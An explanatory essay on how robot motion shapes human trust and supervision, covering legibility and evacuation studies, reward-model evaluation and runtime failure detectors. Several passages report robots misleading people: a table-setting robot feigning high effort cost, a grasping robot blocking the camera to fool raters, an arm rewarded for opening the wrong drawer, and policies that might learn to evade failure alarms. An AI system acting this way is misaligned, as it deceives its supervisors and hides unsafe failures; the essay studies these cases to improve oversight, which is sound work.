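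The study had no trust scale, but its competence ratings are relevant because the robot's actual behaviour varied. With Social Momentum, the robot contributed more than twice as much to avoiding a collision as it did when signalling its destination, so people had good reason to think it more competent. But the controllers that signalled most clearly also gave way most, so the ratings don't show whether people were responding to the clearer signals or to the robot giving way.

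The random-side controller provides a little evidence here. Its encounters were settled almost a second earlier than those with the controller that did not signal, yet both controllers scored 5.05 for competence. Signalling early apparently did not make the robot seem more competent if it might choose the side a person was about to take.

Goyal and colleagues then asked whether legible motion still works on people who aren't paying much attention. Their model represents inattention by a number λ (lambda), which flattens the observer's beliefs about what the robot intends:

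P(intention) ∝ exp(−cost / λ)

The cost measures how poorly the robot's path fits an intention. If the path has a cost of 1 for passing on the left and 2 for passing on the right, an attentive observer (λ = 1) assigns a probability of 0.73 to the robot passing on the left, while a distracted observer (λ = 5) assigns only 0.55.

A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used three of the controllers. Encounters were settled 2.35 seconds before passing with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side controller and 0.81 seconds with no signalling. People also changed speed significantly less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no signalling, but their ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly.

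Legible motion thus helped distracted people walk more smoothly without reliably changing their opinion of the robot. Again, the robot did slightly more of the avoidance with the legible controllers (24% and 23%, compared with 20%), so some of the benefit may have come from the robot giving way. Someone supervising several robots is often distracted too, but has to judge each one, and the benefit disappeared in people's judgements.

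### Following a robot that has made mistakes

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues varied how well a robot performed while leading each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm, and the robot directed participants to an exit. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it perform badly.

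In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which made mistakes such as entering the wrong room and driving in a circle twice. In the emergency, it pointed to a door at the back of the building, although people had come in through another door marked with exit signs. In further trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it afterwards. They began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

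The gap between the two groups was zero, so by the test at the start of this section, trust did not depend on the robot's record. But the groups were small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had made mistakes, a group of 13 would have about a 5% chance of including no refusals. People also had some reason to follow the robot, since one that is bad at finding a meeting room might still have correct information about the exits. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure.

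People were more selective in a later simulation. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) examined how people respond to guidance from robots and to the behaviour of a crowd. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports the results of an online experiment in which the robot had or had not made mistakes on the way to a meeting room. When the emergency began, the robot either led people all the way to an exit or directed them from a fixed position towards the next robot. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

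| Robot's guidance | Crowd running the other way | Followed a robot with no earlier mistakes | Followed a robot that had made mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the way | No | 75% | 60% |
| Led the way | Yes | 45% | Under 12% |
| Pointed the way | No | 27% | 19% |
| Pointed the way | Yes | 2% | 3% |

This experiment varied both the robot's record and how it moved, although neither kind of guidance was legible motion in the usual sense. When there was no crowd, leading the way increased trust in the robot by 48 percentage points among people who had seen no mistakes and by 41 points among those who had. Most of the increase therefore occurred regardless of the robot's record.

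Suppose half of the robots have made mistakes, and the right decision is to follow only the others. When the robot points, people decide correctly 54% of the time, because they refuse most of the good robots as well as most of the bad ones. When the robot leads, people follow more than twice as often, but their decisions improve only slightly, to 58% correct. If they also see a crowd running the other way, they make the right decision about a leading robot roughly 67% of the time. A second reason to doubt the robot may have made people more willing to refuse one that had made mistakes.

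Later work does not settle how people would behave in a real emergency. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a smoke alarm went off unexpectedly during a physical experiment, and about 95% of the 112 participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment mainly compared individuals with groups and one type of guidance with another, so the figure doesn't show whether people would have refused to follow a faulty robot. By contrast, *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that most people in a simulation followed the crowd rather than the robot.

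People may be more careful in simulations because they feel no danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality as a compromise, since it is more immersive than an ordinary simulation and cheaper than filling a building with smoke. It would also let researchers test more kinds of robot failure.

### Designing a better test

An experiment on legible motion could borrow the evacuation design. It would need at least four conditions, with a good and a poor robot each moving legibly in one condition and ordinarily in another. Participants would decide whether to rely on the robot, and the researchers would calculate:

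improvement = (reliance on good robot − reliance on poor robot) with legible motion − the same difference with ordinary motion

A positive result means legible motion helped people tell the robots apart, while zero means any rise in reliance was the same for both robots.

The worse robot's faults also need to affect its movement as real faults would. If researchers program both robots to follow identical paths and make one fail at the last moment, observers can't tell them apart before the failure, however legible the path is. The vehicles in McPherson and colleagues' experiment met this condition because only those that had detected an obstacle turned away from it.

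Few of the other experiments on robot motion and supervision vary the robot's quality. Huang and colleagues varied it when they showed people a policy's critical states, but they didn't study legible motion. Wang and colleagues varied both a robot arm's success rate and its legibility, but their groups were too small to detect any effect of legibility that wasn't very large.

A test of this kind needs many more participants than a simple comparison of trust. Suppose that with ordinary motion, 60% of people rely on each robot, and that with legible motion, 70% rely on the good one and 50% on the poor one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, researchers would need about 740 people making one decision each, compared with about 180 to detect an overall rise in reliance from 50% to 70%. They could use fewer people if each made many decisions, as supervisors do at work, but participants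 would then also learn from the robot's successes and failures. Researchers would have to check whether legible motion still helped once people knew the robot's record.

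## When does motion make an unsafe robot look safe?

A movement helps a supervisor judge whether a robot is safe only if safe and unsafe robots make it at different rates. In the opening example, robots often turned early if they had detected an obstacle but never if they had missed it, so going straight was a warning sign. Training can remove this difference if engineers reward robots for movements that people find reassuring, because a robot that has missed an obstacle can then earn the same reward as one that has detected it.

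Suppose the reassuring movement is a brief slowdown. As before, the robot misses 20 of every 100 obstacles. When it detects an obstacle, it slows down 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if training makes it slow down increasingly often for obstacles it has missed.

| How often the robot slows for an obstacle it has missed | Chance of a miss if it slows | Chance of a miss if it doesn't slow | Likelihood ratio for a miss if it doesn't slow |
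|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 71% | 10 |
| 60% | 14% | 50% | 4 |
| 85% | 19% | 27% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

By the last row, the supervisor learns nothing from the slowdown. A supervisor who still trusts the old rule is worse off than one who ignores the movement, because they will leave every slowing robot alone, including 18 of the 20 that failed to detect the obstacle.

Motion can make an unsafe robot look safe even if nobody intends it to. People who rate only the movement give a slowdown the same score whether or not the robot has detected anything, so their ratings don't distinguish the two cases.

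### When capable and limited robots act alike

Robots can also become impossible to tell apart even when they aren't trained on approval. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023), 13 people built towers of blocks with a robot arm. The arm was sometimes "capable" and could pick up any block, and sometimes "confused" and could stack only small ones. In each round, the person placed a block and then the arm did. They gained half a point if the blocks matched and lost half a point if they didn't, with an extra 0.1 for each tall block.

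Suppose the person thinks the arm is equally likely to be capable or confused. If both types always choose small blocks, the person can do the same and be sure of 0.5 points. If the capable arm would match a tall block, choosing a tall block earns 0.7 points with that arm but loses 0.4 with the confused one, an average of 0.15. In a short game, the team therefore does best if the capable arm also sticks to small blocks. The researchers called such an arm opaque and compared it with a transparent one that chose blocks to reveal its type.

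People identified the opaque arm's type in 48% of trials, no better than guessing, and the transparent arm's type in 75%. They scored higher with the opaque arm and liked working with the two about equally. So how much people like working with a robot is a poor guide to how much they have learned about its limits.

In the researchers' simulations, opaque behaviour was the best choice less often when the interaction lasted longer or the person learned faster. A supervisor who works with the same robots for weeks would therefore gain more from seeing what those robots can't do.

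### The robot that carried one plate

Sagheb's robot and its partner shared an objective, so the robot gained nothing by misleading anyone. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) examined what can happen when the objectives differ. In their main example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Only one of them can carry plates in each round, and they can carry at most two. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table. Each also loses θ × n² points for the effort of carrying n plates in a round. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, but the person doesn't know the robot's.

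If the person did know, the robot would carry two plates in each round. The second plate adds 3θ, or 0.6, to the robot's effort penalty and earns the robot one point. With four plates on the table, the robot scores 4 − 2 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the person scores 4.

The robot can do better by bringing only one plate in the first round and then stopping. A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as it would if they already knew its effort cost. Carrying exactly one plate would make sense only if the first plate were worth the effort (θ below 1) and the second were not (3θ above 1), so the person concludes that θ lies between 1/3 and 1. If they started by treating every value from 0 to 1.5 as equally likely, their average estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true cost. They carry two plates themselves in the second round. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person scores 3 − 0.25 ×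 4 = 2, half of what they would have had.

Realising that the robot may be holding back on purpose isn't enough to protect even a fully rational person. The robot does better by holding back if 3 − θ is greater than 4 − 8θ, which is true whenever θ is above 1/7. The person now puts θ between 1/7 and 1 and estimates it at 4/7. That estimate is still far too high, so the person carries two plates.

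Prior knowledge can help a person resist misleading motion. In another version of the plate-carrying example, the person already believes that carrying plates probably takes the robot little effort. Carrying only one plate would not convince a rational person otherwise, so the robot does best by carrying all four. A trusting person with the same prior knowledge still ends up carrying two. A supervisor therefore needs another source of information about what the robot can do, and needs to remember that the robot may gain from the impression it makes.

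The plate-carrying robot misled the person without being programmed to deceive. That plan scored highest because the robot's objective differed from the person's and it had an accurate model of how the person would interpret its actions. The robot made itself look less able than it was, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that gains by looking safe. For example, if engineers penalise a robot for every intervention, its best plan may include reassuring movements near hazards it has not detected.

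Losey and Sadigh also ran an experiment in which ten people used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart. A virtual robot either helped throughout or began by tipping the pole off balance so that people would take over. People did more of the balancing when the robot tipped the pole, although the pole spent less time upright. They also wrongly concluded that this robot had a different goal. Their agreement that its goal was to keep the pole upright averaged 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.05 and 5.45).

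The researchers had a benign purpose, since patients in rehabilitation can come to rely too much on a robot's help. In one of their simulations, misleading the person even reduced that person's costs. The robot in the experiment followed a simple rule the researchers wrote. The result therefore shows that motion can mislead people about an objective, but not that a robot would discover this on its own. Other researchers have deliberately designed deceptive motion, such as by making a robot set out towards the wrong goal.

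### Rewards for looking right

One robot trained on human approval learned a misleading movement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method developed with DeepMind in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A program estimates which reward would best explain the person's choices, and the robot learns to maximise that reward. One robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which made it look as if it had a grip.

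From that camera angle, a real grasp and a false one looked much the same. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth and tell the two apart. But people were still rewarding what they could see. OpenAI presents the case as an anecdote and doesn't say how often such things happened.

A later case includes measurements, although software rather than a person judged the robot. Engineers now often train robots with visual reward models, which score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead rewarded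 the arm for actually opening the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change that could be due to chance.

The same thing happened on a physical arm. Over 120 trials, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the original policy and 10.0% for the policies trained on actual task completion.

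The scores explain why. Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 to all attempts together. Most failed attempts achieved very little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. In a standard model of this kind of training, the probability of each attempt changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A smaller β lets training move further from the original policy. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its type, successes rise from 17% to about 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to about 23%. Successes score slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both become more common as they replace attempts that achieved little.

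Engineers could easily overlook this problem, because both of the usual checks gave good results. The success rate went up, and Robometer's scores seemed to separate successes from failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random, Robometer gives the success the higher score about 85% of the time. But if the failure is a wrong-drawer one, the figure drops to 54%, close to chance.

People can make a similar mistake. In the betting experiment, many forgave an arm that fluently put the wrong object in the bin. If people like these rated a robot during training, they might reward it for doing the wrong task smoothly.

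### Tying the movement to detection

Designers can keep a movement informative by making it depend on the detection it is meant to reveal. The safe-set controller does this by calculating the early turn from the obstacle's detected position. A policy trained only on people's ratings has no such link and may learn to slow down wherever obstacles are common.

Choosing a movement that reduces the danger also helps. A robot that slows briefly can still hit an obstacle, but one that turns far enough will miss it, whether or not the robot detected it. The supervisor may then be wrong about what the robot detected but right not to step in. This works for only one hazard at a time, since a robot that turns routinely may hit something else.

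Engineers can plant hazards to test whether a slowdown shows that the robot has detected something. They could place an obstacle in its path on some runs, do the same with the relevant sensor covered on others, and leave the path clear on the rest. If the robot slows for 90% of the obstacles it can detect and 5% of those it can't, a slowdown is 18 times as likely when it can detect the obstacle. If it slows equally often with the sensor covered, a slowdown is no evidence of detection. The planted hazards must stay out of the training data, or the robot may just learn to pass the test.

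Luo and colleagues used planted objects in this way. They had an arm stack a bright red cube next to a decoy, and before training they predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more mistakes. In the arrangement they predicted, the share of attempts in which the arm stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, this mistake disappeared.

Their prediction required only a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy. They labelled and scored each attempt, then checked whether attempts with the wrong object scored higher on average than the attempts those could replace. Their predictions were correct in all nine studies, though they made two of them after training.

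Rare situations are harder to test. If a robot passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Random driving would rarely produce the situations that matter, so testers have to create them. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing robots with blocked views, delays, ambiguous goals and conditions outside the training data. They also want researchers to report rare and extreme behaviour, because one unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary trials.

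### Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance

A sensor on each drawer would have detected the wrong-drawer failures, however good the attempt looked. Luo and colleagues built a similar check into the reward. After each simulated attempt, their program put every object not named in the instruction back where it had started, redrew the images and scored them again. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer then got no credit for it. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical arm and succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies. The method requires a simulator that can move objects back, so it can't directly correct a reward calculated from real camera footage.

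Supervisors also need evidence while the robot is working. Automatic failure detectors can provide some by monitoring signals that a person can't see. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector, FIPER, which combines two signs of trouble.

The first sign is that the robot's camera images look unfamiliar. One neural network learns to copy another network's fixed, arbitrary outputs on images from successful runs. When it copies them poorly, the robot is probably seeing something new.

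The second sign is that the robot's possible next actions are widely scattered. FIPER samples many action plans from the policy at once. Plans to pass an obstacle on the left or the right form two tight groups, which is normal, but plans spread in every direction suggest that the policy is uncertain. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signs have been strong over a short period.

Across five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. If a robot failed in 10 of 100 runs, FIPER would raise an alarm in about 9 of the failures and 32 of the successes, so only about 22% of its alarms would be real. An alarm was 2.6 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one (a likelihood ratio of 0.91/0.35). A stricter threshold raised the ratio to 4.5 by cutting false alarms to 16%,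 but it caught only 72% of failures.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP* that a policy may be about to fail while everything still looks normal. Their detector scores the current camera image and predicts what the robot will see after its proposed action, so it can warn before the robot moves. In simulated tasks with a policy called OpenVLA, it was slightly less accurate than another detector, FIPER, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But in failed runs its first alarm came 33% of the way through on average, compared with 81% for FIPER, with missed failures counted as 100%. Their detector learns from labelled failures, whereas FIPER needs only successful runs.

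Other detectors use the policy's internal activity. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the error was in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in the timing of the grip. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break the policy's activity into simpler features and label those that reliably match something in the task, such as "gripper near the bowl". If the feature for an upcoming grip is active but the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, the error is probably in the timing.

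They tested the method on a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Their best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be from about 39% to 94%, and the false alarm rate could be as high as about 53%. The alarm came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Operators typically stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, so the alarms seem to have come around the start of the failure rather than well before it.

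The detector did worse when the arm had to stack two cups inside a third. It caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. Its written explanations were also unreliable, correctly identifying what went wrong in only 3 of the 8 stove failures the researchers could check. Reading the policy's internal activity therefore avoids relying on how the motion looks, but it doesn't fully explain what went wrong.

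### Does the detector only measure time?

A failure detector can score well without predicting failure. In many tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until the time limit, so an alarm that goes off after a fixed time will flag most failures and few successes.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing FIPER with a clock that used no sensors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that didn't. They also scored FIPER on the runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length, counting only alarms raised by then. The clock always scores 0.5 on this test because every remaining run has lasted equally long.

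| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.97 | 1.00 | Too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. To confirm the cause, the researchers ran a different robot policy on 816 new attempts and changed only the rule for when a run ended. The clock scored 0.50 when every run had a fixed length and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

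FIPER's alarms may still reflect more than elapsed time. On a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER, and it did clearly worse on the block-stacking and rope-folding tasks. FIPER also did better than chance early in the sorting and stacking tasks. But its early scores are much lower than its full-length ones, and a supervisor who can see how long a task has taken doesn't need a detector to measure that.

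Li and colleagues then tested how much camera images improve predictions based on the robot's state and actions. In 1,248 new attempts at two tasks, images improved predictions by 0.0035 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had decided in advance that an improvement below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that these detectors give useful early warning or improve interventions.

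Ahmed and colleagues similarly compared their detector with a rule based only on time, which raised an alarm when an attempt outlasted 95% of successful ones. The rule raised an alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the detector took 10 to 28 steps. The detector was clearly doing more than timing the attempt, but an alarm after a failure begins helps only if the supervisor still has time to act.

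Training could also make failure detectors less useful. If engineers rewarded a policy for avoiding alarms, it might learn to fail without setting them off, just as a robot rewarded for approval might learn to fail while looking safe. A detector is better evidence if engineers keep it out of the training reward.

### Three kinds of evidence for trustworthiness

Pagliarani and colleagues propose that anyone who calls a robot trustworthy should provide evidence that its physical risk is bounded, its behaviour is intelligible and people's expectations of it are accurate. The evidence must apply to particular users, tasks and conditions. They want researchers to report the three separately, because a single combined score could hide a failure on one behind good results on another.

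For physical risk, they measure how far the robot stays within a limit. If the limit is a contact force, the safety margin is:

margin = 1 − measured force / maximum allowed force

If the limit is 100 newtons, a contact of 60 newtons leaves a margin of 0.4, while a contact of 120 newtons exceeds the limit and gives a margin of −0.2. Before each action, the robot predicts a cautious lower bound for the margin. It should act only if this bound is above zero, and otherwise use a planned fallback such as stopping. Engineers then check how often the real margin falls below the predicted bound. Because they measure the force with instruments, a robot can't pass this test by moving in a reassuring way.

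A robot's behaviour is intelligible when people can anticipate its movements and recognise its goal early. The researchers suggest using demonstrations and how often people intervene to estimate what people expect. In one version of their score, a movement counts as more predictable if people are less likely to interrupt it. This is a reasonable measure of what people expect, but using it as the only training reward would recreate the problem in the first table, because a robot could raise its score by looking normal while it failed.

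To check expectations, researchers ask people what they think the robot can do and compare their answers with its measured limits. They need to report overestimates and underestimates separately because the two have different consequences. The framework also borrows the ideas of resolution and specificity from earlier work on trust in automation. Trust has good resolution if it varies with the robot's ability, so that people trust a robot more if it grasps successfully 90% of the time than if it does so 60% of the time. It has good specificity if it applies to the right task, so that someone who trusts a robot to pick up a cup doesn't automatically trust it to hand the cup over safely.

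The researchers apply their framework to a humanoid robot with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Engineers would measure the force of possible contacts along the arms and at the grippers, where fingers could get pinched. They would test whether patients and bystanders can tell where and when the handover will happen. They would also ask how hard the patient expects the robot to press and compare the answer with the measured force. They would repeat all three checks after any design change, since a softer arm might press more gently but be harder to control.

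Such a robot can also look safer than it is for reasons other than motion. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that soft surfaces, large eyes and carefully chosen demonstration videos can build trust before anyone has seen what a robot can do. They cite a study in which people followed a visibly faulty home robot's instructions to do irreversible things, even though they rated it less trustworthy.

The framework is still a proposal, and the paper does not show that robots that meet its requirements cause fewer injuries or receive more appropriate trust. It also predicts that people's judgement will change with use. A patient may become more confident after dozens of uneventful handovers while the robot's joints and sensors slowly wear out, and a single-session study would miss this.
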